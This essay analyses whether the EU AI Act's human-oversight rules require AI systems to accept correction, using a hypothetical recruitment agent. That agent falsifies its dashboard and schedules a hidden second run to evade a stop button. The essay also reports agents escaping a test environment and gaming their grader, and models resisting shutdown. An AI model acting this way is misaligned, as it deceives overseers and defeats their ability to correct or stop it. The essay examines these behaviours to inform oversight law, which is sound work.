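# Whether human oversight laws require AI systems to accept correction

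## What a law can ask for when it asks for human oversight

Human oversight, in the law on artificial intelligence, means that a person can watch an AI system while it runs and step in when something goes wrong. The European Union made it a legal requirement in the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and that the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Lawmakers elsewhere have used blunter terms. A South Korean statute provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives both examples and argues that talk of buttons and switches hides most of the difficulty, because stopping a machine takes more than a device for stopping it.

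Rules of this kind usually describe something a person can do. Whether the system has to respond is a separate matter, and a rule can leave it open. Some vocabulary helps here. An intervention is any act by which a person changes, overrides, reverses or stops what a system is doing, and the overseer is the person who has the job of overseeing it. A system accepts correction if an authorised person's intervention takes effect on what the system does and the system does not work against it. (Researchers in AI safety use the word corrigibility for the corresponding property of an AI.)

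### Four different demands

A legislator who wants human oversight can write at least four different things into the rule:

1. Somebody has the job of watching the system.
2. The system has a control, such as a stop button, for that person to use.
3. The control works, so that pressing the button changes what happens.
4. The system does not act against the control or against the person using it.

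People often don't distinguish between these in ordinary speech, but an example shows how they differ. A company uses an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to handle job applications. The agent reads CVs, ranks the applicants and emails the rejections. One morning, the recruiter who oversees it notices that it is rejecting everyone with a gap in their employment history.

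Suppose the software gives the recruiter only a dashboard with no controls. The company has its overseer, but the recruiter can only phone the vendor.

Suppose the recruiter also has a stop button, but it stops only the agent and not the mail server. When the recruiter presses it, the screen shows the word "stopped", but four hundred rejections that the agent had already sent to the mail server still go out.

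The vendor fixes this, and the button now halts the ranking and empties the mail queue every time someone presses it. But the agent has instructions to fill the vacancy by Friday, and halts make that harder. It starts recording its rejections as withdrawals by the applicants, so the dashboard looks normal and the recruiter has no reason to press the button. Or the recruiter does press it and the run ends, but an hour later a second run, which the agent had scheduled under another account, picks up the list. One could call this last case a button failure too, since the rejections continued, but the mail queue was a design fault that nobody had thought of, whereas the system set up the second run to complete its task.

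An AI system accepts correction only if its controls work and it does not act against them. Lawmakers have had little practice with systems that act against their controls. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, as Perez points out, and even Volkswagen's cars cheated on emissions tests because managers and engineers had programmed them to. Regulators could therefore assume that only people evade rules. Perez thinks this assumption no longer holds, and cites an incident of July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, under test with reduced safeguards, escaped from their test environment onto the internet and tried to get round the program that was marking their work. About 700 of them broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which noticed the attack and shut it down. Because the agents were escaping containment, the incident is weak evidence about how an agent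 treats a stop button. It is decent evidence that current agents can get round a control, which is enough to support the recruitment example.

Meeting a stronger one of the four demands also doesn't guarantee that the weaker ones are met. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Anyone present could have pressed the button, and the escalator could not resist being stopped, but there was no one at the spot whose job was to stop it.

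Even with a named overseer, a system may issue decisions without that person's involvement. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. A gate must contribute before the process can produce its decision, so no rejection goes out until the recruiter signs it off. A switch can redirect or halt a process that otherwise runs by itself, so rejections go out even while the recruiter is at lunch. An older scale of automation levels places the two next to each other. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step gives the person a different kind of role.

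Timing also limits what a person can correct. A recruiter who reads the logs once a week can correct next week's decisions but cannot recall those already sent, and some systems act too fast for anyone to step in. For those systems, Baum and Laux describe a form of control in which people set limits beforehand and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. They expect this to matter more for AI agents, which may act too fast and at too large a scale for a person watching a screen to keep up.

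They treat the human oversight demanded by the AI Act as a switch plus a requirement that the overseer be prepared and able to intervene effectively, not merely in a position to intervene. This requirement partly meets the third demand, since nobody can intervene effectively with a switch that does nothing. It is much less clear whether it also covers a system that conceals what it has done.

### The AI Act as a product-safety law

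The EU regulates AI systems roughly as it regulates toys and medical devices. The AI Act is part of the New Legislative Framework, a common scheme for product rules that dates from 2008. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces the Act's vocabulary, including "provider" and "CE marking", to that scheme.

The EU AI Act first sets requirements on the product, and the strictest apply to high-risk AI systems. These fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring credit, scoring exams and sorting CVs for recruitment (the last is the Commission's example). The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, typically as a safety component. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight (Article 14).

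Most of the duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as the party that makes an AI system, or has it made, and then supplies it to others or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its own authority. In the recruitment example, the software vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built the tool for its own use would be both.

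The requirements are general, so European standards bodies, at the Commission's request, turn them into specifications that engineers can build to. Once the Official Journal cites such a harmonised standard, a system that meets it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may show compliance some other way, but the presumption gives them a strong reason to follow the standard. Much of what human oversight will mean in practice therefore depends on standards committees, which are running late, having missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on providers' quality management, with the rest still in development.

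No public authority licenses a high-risk system before it goes on sale, which *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) stresses is a choice of regulatory design. Instead, the system goes through a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets the requirements. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that in most cases providers may do this assessment themselves if they keep extensive technical documentation, though some systems must be assessed by an outside "notified body". The provider then issues an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Once systems are on the market, national market surveillance authorities check them. These authorities can have a system corrected, restricted or withdrawn, and fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million.

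This structure affects who can answer for each of the four demands. The vendor can build the button, make it work and test how the agent behaves around it, but only the employer can ensure that a competent recruiter is present when the agent is in use.

It also assumes that a product keeps the properties it had when it was sold, which is truer of simple appliances than of AI agents. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act addresses later changes through the concept of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Rewriting the recruitment tool's stop function could well qualify. If the agent finds a new way around an untouched stop function, it is hard to say whether the system has changed at all.

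*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as combining product-safety law with the protection of fundamental rights. A laboratory can reproduce the fault in a toy that chokes a child, but the harm is harder to define when a recruitment tool turns away qualified people. It is therefore also harder to say what a successful intervention would have to achieve.

### Models and systems

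Article 14 applies to AI systems, and a model is only the part of a system that produces outputs. In the recruitment example, the model may be a large language model that takes in a CV and returns a score and a draft email. The system also includes the software, tools and permissions that turn those outputs into actions, such as the mail server connection, the dashboard and the stop button.

The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". According to recital 97, part of its explanatory preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) concludes that even a researcher's online demo can count as a system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards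 and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of models. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

Two of their cases show why the boundary between model and system matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of an app named AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the system because components outside the underlying model had elicited the output. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system but may well have left the data embedded in the model.

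Something similar can happen with oversight. Stop buttons, mail queues and access rights are parts of the system, and the vendor can fix them. A tendency to work round interruptions may come from the model's training, even if it appears only with particular instructions and tools. The vendor of a recruitment tool may well have bought the model from another company, and would then be answerable for a system whose most awkward behaviour comes from a component it didn't make. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many systems, in a separate chapter with its own duties.

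### The dates after the 2026 amendment

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and a year later to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and, as the law firm Cooley notes, entered into force on 27 July. According to its recitals, the EU postponed the requirements because the standards and the national supervisory authorities were late.

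The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Its list of changes goes straight from Article 11 to Article 17. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and labels any new or amended passages, has no such labels.

Article 14, the oversight article, no longer applies directly to machinery, which has moved to a different part of the Act. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where sector rules that protect people at least as well may apply instead of Articles 9 to 15.

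The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant start date only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the recitals, one lawfully sold unit is enough to extend this exemption to all later units of the same type and model. A vendor that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change, since vendors seldom go long without changing such software. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

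## What Article 14 requires of the system itself

Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while the systems are in use. The aim, under Article 14(2), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do. Article 14 does not use the words "obey" or "respond", so any requirement in the Act that a system respond has to come mainly from that list. No court has ruled on the point, since the article does not yet apply.

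### Which verbs need the system

The list begins with understanding and monitoring the system (point a), staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (point b), and interpreting the output correctly (point c). Points (d) and (e) cover the actions a person can take in response. Some of these actions need no help from the system. *Judges-in-the-loop?* discusses judges who review each output of a decision-support system and choose whether to override, disregard or defer to it. A judge who thinks a risk score is nonsense can decide the case without it. Other actions make little sense unless the system changes what it is doing.

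| Verb | Object | Can the person do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee, 14(1) | The system in use | Only in part. Anyone can watch, but the system has to give a true picture, and "effectively" suggests more than watching |
| Decide not to use, 14(4)(d) | The system | Yes, before it starts. Once it is running, this amounts to stopping it |
| Disregard, 14(4)(d) | An output | Yes, if the output waits for a person |
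| Override, 14(4)(d) | An output | Yes, if the person takes the final decision. No, if the system does |
| Reverse, 14(4)(d) | An output | Seldom. Some software usually has to undo the result |
| Intervene, 14(4)(e) | The system's operation | No |
| Interrupt, 14(4)(e) | The system | No |

Overriding a system is harder when it acts by itself. A recruiter who reads a ranking can override it without the software's help by inviting the applicant in fortieth place. If an agent sends the invitations, the recruiter can only enter a different choice, which has no effect unless the agent acts on it.

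Reversing an output is harder because the system has already acted. A recruitment system can reverse a rejection by changing it back to "under review" in its database, but it cannot unsend the rejection email. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and code deployment as actions for which review after the fact may not be enough. To give the overseer real power over such actions, a provider has to make the system wait before taking them. The system could hold only the action that needs a human decision and continue with steps that don't depend on it.

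Point (d) has the overseer override or reverse an output, while point (e) has them intervene in the system's operation. This difference also matters, because someone who can correct every output of a ranking tool may still have no control over the tool. The European Commission's summary of the article, which is not legally binding, blurs the distinction with the phrase "override the system".

Point (d) is about what the overseer can decide "in any particular situation", so the choice among these verbs seems to belong to the overseer, who cannot choose an option that the provider left out. A provider might argue that it can offer only the cheapest option because "or" joins most of the verbs, but the grammar doesn't really support this. Under that reading, a tool whose results a person can ignore would satisfy point (d) even if nobody could reverse them.

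### The argument for a duty on the system

The argument that the system must respond has three premises:

1. The duty is about design. It applies to how the provider builds and supplies the system.
2. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled" to interrupt it.
3. Nobody is enabled to interrupt a system that does not stop.

If all three hold, a provider breaks Article 14 by selling a system that keeps running after the overseer presses stop. Perez reads point (e) similarly, as a duty on the provider to supply a system that the deployer's overseers can interrupt. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, also separate requirements on "the system itself" from those on the human. They worked from the provisional agreement of early 2024, whose stop clause matches the final one in substance.

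The design premise must hold even under Article 14(3)(b), which lets the provider leave measures to the deployer. A vendor could try to use this option to avoid building anything. Its manual might tell the employer to appoint a trained recruiter and have the IT department cut the agent's network access in an emergency. Griesel and Matschak accept that a provider may identify measures without building them in, but observe that the deployer depends on the provider's groundwork, so a provider who picks the wrong measures limits what the deployer can do. The employer can cut the agent's network access only if the agent runs somewhere the employer controls.

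Article 14(3)(b) affects where the stop mechanism sits. An external cut-off can be enough, and for some systems it may be better than a button inside the software. But the provision is hard to read as permission to sell a system that nobody can stop, because Article 14(4) applies to the system as the provider supplies it, whichever kind of measure the provider chose.

The phrase "when technically feasible" qualifies only the built-in measures of Article 14(3)(a). A provider who cannot build in a stop must still identify a measure the deployer can carry out, and Article 14(1) has no feasibility exception. If neither kind of measure makes effective oversight possible, then on a strict reading the provider may not sell the system for a high-risk use.

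*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats points (d) and (e) as design requirements for providers, but argues that they presuppose a kind of control that is difficult to establish for agents in practice. The article's wording fits better with keeping agents that nobody can control out of high-risk uses than with relaxing the requirements for them. That would be harsh for the makers of such agents, and a sympathetic regulator might relax the requirements anyway. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from the word "effective". It argues that if stepping in after an agent has acted is not effective enough, providers have to design agents so that people can also oversee them in advance.

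The premise about enabling is weaker, because the overseer need only have the listed abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". Some systems can therefore do without some of them, and the provider makes the first judgement about which. The criteria are in Article 14(3), which requires measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. All three tend to raise the demands on an agent that acts without waiting for approval. Griesel and Matschak add that the systems in question are high-risk by definition, so the demands should be high in general. However, the expert group that advised the Commission before it drafted the Act saw oversight as one safeguard among several, and Griesel and Matschak read its report as allowing intensive testing to make up for weaker supervision. A provider with an excellent test record could therefore argue that a simple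 stop function is proportionate, but it would be much harder to argue this for a stop function that does nothing.

As for the last premise, "enable" is a loose word. A lifeguard's training and equipment enable rescues even though some swimmers still drown, and a system's occasional failure to stop might not show that its overseer lacked the ability to stop it. But "interrupt" only applies where something stops, and point (e) requires a procedure that allows the system to come to a halt. Baum and Laux argue that a person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgement, is not an overseer in the Act's sense. A person with excellent judgement whose stop button doesn't work seems no better placed. The premise is strongest for a system that never stops, and it weakens as failures become rarer.

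So the argument holds for the third of the four demands set out earlier, that the control changes what happens. Article 14 doesn't separately mention the fourth, that the system does not act against the control or the person using it. The system's inclinations matter only through their effects on what overseers can do. For example, the agent that records its rejections as withdrawals by the applicants may have a stop button that works perfectly, so point (e) is little help. But point (a) requires that the overseer can "duly monitor" the system's operation and detect and address anomalies, and a falsified dashboard prevents this whether the cause is a bug or the agent's pursuit of its deadline. By the same logic, an agent with a strong tendency to evade its controls could comply if external limits reliably kept that tendency from having any effect.

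### Readings that centre on the person

Several commentators focus more on the person overseeing the system than on the system itself. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), the chapter organises effective oversight around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A system that does not respond to its overseer would presumably count as a bad environment, but all three headings are framed around the person. The same summary says Article 14 requires providers to build the conditions for effective oversight into their systems, so Fink is not arguing against a design duty.

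Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asks who is to oversee what, and when. Writing about the 2021 proposal, Enqvist called its oversight requirement the first in European law to be both general and sharply worded. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, states the standard most bluntly, saying that the article requires only that a human be able to override, not that one be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, is mainly interested in whether people keep the skill to override. Bauer notes that a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained somebody but cannot easily see whether that person could overturn a result.

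These readings don't contradict the argument for a system that responds. But they show how a provider and a deployer could satisfy most of what lawyers write about through good training and clear lines of authority, while barely examining how the system responds. This puts the overseer at risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. That is a good practical reason to prefer the reading that requires the provider to supply a working control.

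### How the stop clause changed

Griesel and Matschak recount that the Commission's 2020 White Paper, written before it had drafted any law, already included the ability to correct a system in real time or disable it as a form of human oversight. The White Paper also counted limits that designers build into a system, such as a point at which the system hands the decision to a human.

The stop clause in the 2021 proposal required that the overseer be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but it did not specify what state the system should end up in. Critics found this too crude. For example, switching off an AI system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could kill the patient.

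In June 2023 the European Parliament added to the clause a requirement that the system halt in a safe state. That requirement survived into the final text, though a safe state is hard to define for an AI agent. Parliament also added an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The negotiators dropped that exception. Griesel and Matschak call the omission "not understandable", because in some medical tasks a human who steps in may do worse than the machine.

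The omission is easier to defend than they allow. Nearly every stop harms performance in some sense. Under the exception, the vendor of the recruitment agent could have argued that any halt before Friday made the agent worse at filling the vacancy, and this might have excused the behaviour that made a stop necessary. Without the exception, a provider has to rely on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which can cover the operating theatre without naming performance as a reason to keep going. It isn't certain that the negotiators intended this. They may have thought that the general words were enough.

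In another, less noticed change, the final text requires the provider to supply the system itself in such a way that people can do the listed things. The 2021 proposal had placed that requirement on the oversight measures. The change makes it harder for a provider to treat oversight as a matter of staffing and manuals. The final text also lowers the demands on overseers, who must properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, whereas the Commission had wanted them to "fully" understand its capacities and limitations. The legislators accepted that nobody fully understands some of these systems, which makes a working control more important.

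### What the preamble adds

The Act's clearest language about the system's own behaviour is in *Recital 73* of its preamble. Oversight measures should, "where appropriate", place built-in limits on the system's operation that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and make the system "responsive to the human operator". Taken alone, this comes close to saying that a system must accept correction.

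The EU's Court of Justice, however, held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998) it added that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) it ruled out using a preamble to interpret provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording. Nobody could therefore fine a provider for breaching Recital 73, but a court could use the recital to interpret "effectively" and "enabled" in Article 14, since a responsive system is well within the ordinary meaning of both words.

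How far this helps depends on the phrase "where appropriate". It more plausibly excludes systems for which responsiveness has no use, such as a program that prints a score and shuts down, than makes responsiveness optional, as a provider will argue. The drafting history is a better argument against relying on the recital. The 2021 proposal already had the same words about constraints and responsiveness in its preamble. Over the next three years, the legislators rewrote the stop clause and the opening of Article 14(4) but left this sentence in the preamble, which suggests they did not want a general duty of responsiveness.

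The recital is still useful because it separates constraints that the system cannot override from responsiveness, and an engineer would build the two differently. As a constraint, a mail server might refuse to send more than fifty rejections an hour from an account whose settings the agent has no permission to change. Responsiveness depends on how the agent itself reacts. Griesel and Matschak think that the recital answers the worry that some AI systems work to escape outside control. Constraints go further towards answering that worry than responsiveness does. Perez surveys mathematical results on agents that pursue goals, including a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot encode the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. The penalty for disobedience would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so the designer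 has to rank the command above every other objective. Perez concludes that where nothing inside the agent can ensure that it stops, the law should rely on permissions and external layers that work without the agent's cooperation.

### What Articles 9 and 15 add

Article 14(2) presents oversight as especially important where risks persist despite the other requirements for high-risk systems. Two of those requirements are relevant to stopping a system, though neither mentions stopping.

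Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process in which it identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduces them through design as far as technically feasible, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but it chooses those thresholds itself, which is a weakness. These duties partly fill a gap in Article 14, which does not mention resistance to shutdown. Perez cites controlled tests in which some leading language models resisted shutdown while a task was incomplete. After such results, the provider of an agent built on a similar model would struggle to call resistance unforeseeable and would have to assess it as a risk.

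Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. A stop function that works in the laboratory but fails under load is arguably a robustness failure. The cybersecurity provisions are less helpful because they mainly cover outsiders who tamper with a system, rather than an agent that gets round its own controls.

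Measures that make a system robust can also make it harder to stop. Article 15 suggests achieving robustness through redundancy and backup plans, and a common form of redundancy is a program that restarts any process that stops running. Unless engineers have designed that program to distinguish a crash from a human stop, it will restart an agent that the overseer has just halted.

### Four systems

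The first example is a tool that scores job applicants and lets the recruiter ignore the scores. The recruiter can do nearly everything alone. They can disregard a score by not looking at it, and closing the window is probably enough to stop the tool. The danger is that people don't ignore scores. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee ligament tears from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That is a problem for point (b), and making the system easier to correct would not solve it. If the tool instead hides everyone who scores below 40, the recruiter cannot disregard scores they never see, so the system must reveal the hidden applicants on request for the recruiter to be able to do what point (d) describes.

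Suppose an AI system controls the pumps at a waterworks, as a safety component of the kind listed in Annex III, and sets the speed of each pump every second. An operator sees pressure rising in an old main and turns one pump down to 40%. If the controller restores its own setting a second later, it has received the correction and undone it. The controller acts on the pumps directly, so the operator can't just ignore its output, and every verb except "oversee" depends on the system's response. The argument for a duty on the system is strongest in this case, and proportionality strengthens it further. The provider can still choose how to meet that duty. A switch that disconnects the controller and hands the pump to the operator would be enough, even if the deployer installs it, as long as the provider has designed the controller so that somebody can disconnect it safely.

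A system that stops and then resumes is a harder case. Interruptions and halts can be temporary, so an agent that pauses and restarts five minutes later has arguably satisfied point (e). Perez notes that the Act does not specify the conditions under which operation may resume. Point (d) is a better basis for an objection. It lets the overseer decide not to use the system, and a system that restarts without anyone's permission is in use against that decision. It shouldn't matter whether a maintenance program restarted the system or the agent had scheduled a run under another account, since the overseer loses the same power either way. A restart that the manual describes and the overseer can cancel is different, because the overseer still decides whether the system is used.

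Article 14 doesn't specify how reliably a system must obey a stop command, and "effectively" does not mean "infallibly". If a system obeys 99 times in 100 and its failures are random, there is about a 63% chance of at least one failure in a hundred presses of the stop button. That may be tolerable for a tool that sorts CVs, but it plainly isn't for a pump. The standard engineering remedy is to add a second stop. If the second stop also fails once in a hundred times, independently of the first, both will fail together about once in ten thousand times.

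An agent's failures to stop may not be random. If it ignores the stop only when halting would keep it from finishing its task, the one failure in a hundred could come when stopping matters most, and a second stop that the agent can also get round may fail at the same moment. An average from routine tests would then be a poor measure of effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in such varied settings. This agent would pass a checklist because it has a stop button. Only tests in which stopping would keep the agent from finishing its task would reveal the pattern. Once the provider knows about the pattern, Article 9 requires it to reduce the risk, whatever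 the average failure rate.

### Whether a correction has to last

If the recruiter reverses the agent's rejection of an applicant with a gap in her employment history, and the agent rejects the next such applicant ten minutes later, it has accepted the correction without learning from it.

Point (d) does not seem to require the agent to generalise from a correction. It concerns a "particular situation" and the output in that situation, so the recruiter is entitled to have this applicant back in the running and to keep her there. The correction has to hold for that decision until somebody with authority changes it, and a system that reverts on its own, like the pump that returns to its old speed, does not meet that requirement. Limiting the duty to the decision at hand makes some sense, since overseers make mistakes, and a system that turned every reversal into a rule would spread them.

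Other parts of the article go further. Point (a) has the overseer "detecting and addressing anomalies", and undoing instances of a pattern one at a time does not address it while the agent keeps producing hundreds more. Point (e) allows the overseer to intervene in the system's operation, which could include changing the rule about employment gaps. A lasting correction matters even more where people do not review individual decisions. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer checks only that the overall results stay within a defined level of parity. This overseer has no single case to correct, so a correction would achieve nothing unless it applied to later decisions.

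If the overseer cannot change the rule, the remaining option under Article 14 is to stop using the system, and a lasting repair is up to the provider. When a system does not conform to the Act, Article 20 requires its provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. EUR-Lex's table of the Parliament's 2023 amendments lists "to disable it" as an addition, and the final article includes those words. This duty applies only when a system breaches the Act, and a system that lets the recruiter reverse every bad rejection one by one may not breach Article 14.

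## Who must intervene, and who can order a stop

Article 14 of the AI Act makes the provider give overseers a way to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use it. If a recruiter watches an agent reject every applicant with an employment gap and doesn't stop it, the recruiter breaks no duty of their own under the Act. The duties to act fall on companies and public authorities, and different circumstances trigger them.

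| Who acts | Trigger | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer, 14(4) | Their own judgement | They can interrupt the system but need not |
| Deployer, 26(5) | Reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk | It must suspend its use of the system |
| Provider, 20(1) | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | It must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
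| Market surveillance authority, 79 | Its finding that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act | It must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and act itself if the operator doesn't |
| Market surveillance authority, 82 | Its finding that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | It must order the operator to remove the risk |

Perez points out that no one has to confirm at any of these steps that the system has stopped running. The Act mostly requires the parties to notify one another. A deployer that suspends use of a system must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and a provider that takes corrective action must tell its distributors, deployers and importers.

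### The deployer's duties

The deployer depends on the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures under Article 13(3)(d). Article 16(a) also requires the provider to ensure that the system meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. Perez notes that the only technical measures Article 13 singles out are those that help people interpret the system's outputs. The instructions for a recruitment tool must therefore explain how to read a ranking. They must also describe the stop function, since it is an oversight measure, but Article 13 doesn't expressly require them to cover how long a stop takes or what keeps running afterwards.

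Deployers must follow the system's instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Authority" should mean that a recruiter overseeing an AI agent may stop it without first getting a manager's approval.

According to the commentary from In Principle, no provision expressly requires a deployer to keep a high-risk system under human oversight. Read literally, the duty to assign oversight to competent people could settle only who does the job if the deployer decides to have it done. The commentary rejects that reading because the instructions must contain oversight measures and the deployer must follow the instructions, so the duty exists indirectly. Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe how they implement oversight, which assumes that they do. This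 conclusion seems right, also because an order to assign a task normally means that somebody has to do it. But the indirect argument is much weaker if the provider leaves oversight out of its instructions.

The duty to suspend is firmer. A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, "shall suspend the use of that system". The words "without undue delay" apply to informing the provider and the authority, so the suspension has no stated deadline, though a court would be unlikely to excuse an employer that informed them promptly but kept using the system for another week. Banks can satisfy the duty to monitor a system by following their sector's governance rules, but they can't satisfy the duty to suspend this way.

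Article 26(5) also strengthens the case that Article 14 requires a system to respond to a stop command. Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use, and many rent software that runs on someone else's servers. An employer cannot reliably comply if the agent keeps sending rejections after the recruiter has pressed stop. The two articles are consistent only if the provider has supplied a working way to stop the system.

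However, an organization that suspends a system stops only its own use of it. If ten employers use the same recruitment tool and one suspends it, the other nine can keep using it until the provider or an authority acts.

### The provider and the authority

Providers must act on breaches of the Act, while deployers must act on risks. If an employer reports that the stop button did nothing, that is evidence of a breach of Article 14, so the provider must act immediately for every customer with the same fault. If the button works but the employer finds a risk that doesn't breach the Act, the employer must suspend use of the system, but Article 20(1) doesn't require the provider to correct anything.

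A provider can switch off a system that runs on its own servers, but it may have to ask customers to switch off copies that run on theirs. If another company has put its name on the system or substantially modified it, the provider's duties pass to that company under Article 25, even if the original provider still operates the underlying model.

The market surveillance authority comes next. In Principle observes that its powers under Article 79 cover any AI system, not only high-risk ones. The authority sets the operator's deadline, which can be at most 15 working days, or less where sector rules require it. An agent that sends 400 rejections a day could send 6,000 in that time, though the authority could set a deadline of a few hours. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system.

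Article 82 covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act. It has less effect across borders than the procedure for non-compliant systems. When the EU finds a national measure against a non-compliant system justified, every member state must restrict that system. For a compliant system, the European Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified, and may propose other measures.

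Most of these powers concern sales. Withdrawal takes a product off the market but doesn't affect copies already in use. Public authorities can order a running system stopped mainly through a recall, which Article 3(16) defines to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have.

### Perez's two criticisms

Perez argues that no public authority may use the stop function that Article 14 requires. This reading of the Act is correct, because Article 14(4)(e) gives the function to the deployer's overseers and no provision lets an official use it.

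This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because an authority that orders a recall can have the operator disable the system, and the operator may well do so by pressing the stop button. Giving officials their own remote stop would also let anyone able to impersonate an official shut down a waterworks. Perez recognises this danger and wants systems to authenticate stop commands.

The lack of speed and proof is more serious. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are 15 days in general, ten days after a death and two days for the most disruptive cases. An operator could also report in good faith that it has disabled an agent, unaware that a second run continues under another account.

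The amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 partly fills the second gap. It gives the AI Office, a body within the Commission, sole supervision of two kinds of systems. The first kind are those whose provider, or a company in the same corporate group, also developed the general-purpose model inside them, although some of these, such as systems for critical infrastructure, stay with national authorities. The second kind are those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. When the AI Office orders the operator of one of these systems to comply, the operator must describe the measures it has taken once they are in place. The AI Office isn't obliged to check the operator's account, but it can find out whether an agent has really stopped, because it can inspect premises, demand access to the system and fine a company for misleading answers.

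Perez's second criticism is that the Act largely leaves the regulated firm to judge whether the trigger has been met. The provider decides whether it has reason to see a breach, and the deployer decides whether it has reason to see a risk. The deployer uses instructions that the provider wrote and has no independent way to find out what they omit.

This is true initially, but "reason to consider" is partly an objective test. An employer that received fifty complaints had reason to consider a risk even if it noticed nothing, and an authority could later say so. Authorities can also act on their own findings. Perez counts Articles 79 and 82 among the triggers that require someone to have already detected a breach. That is true of Article 79 but not of Article 82, which covers systems that comply.

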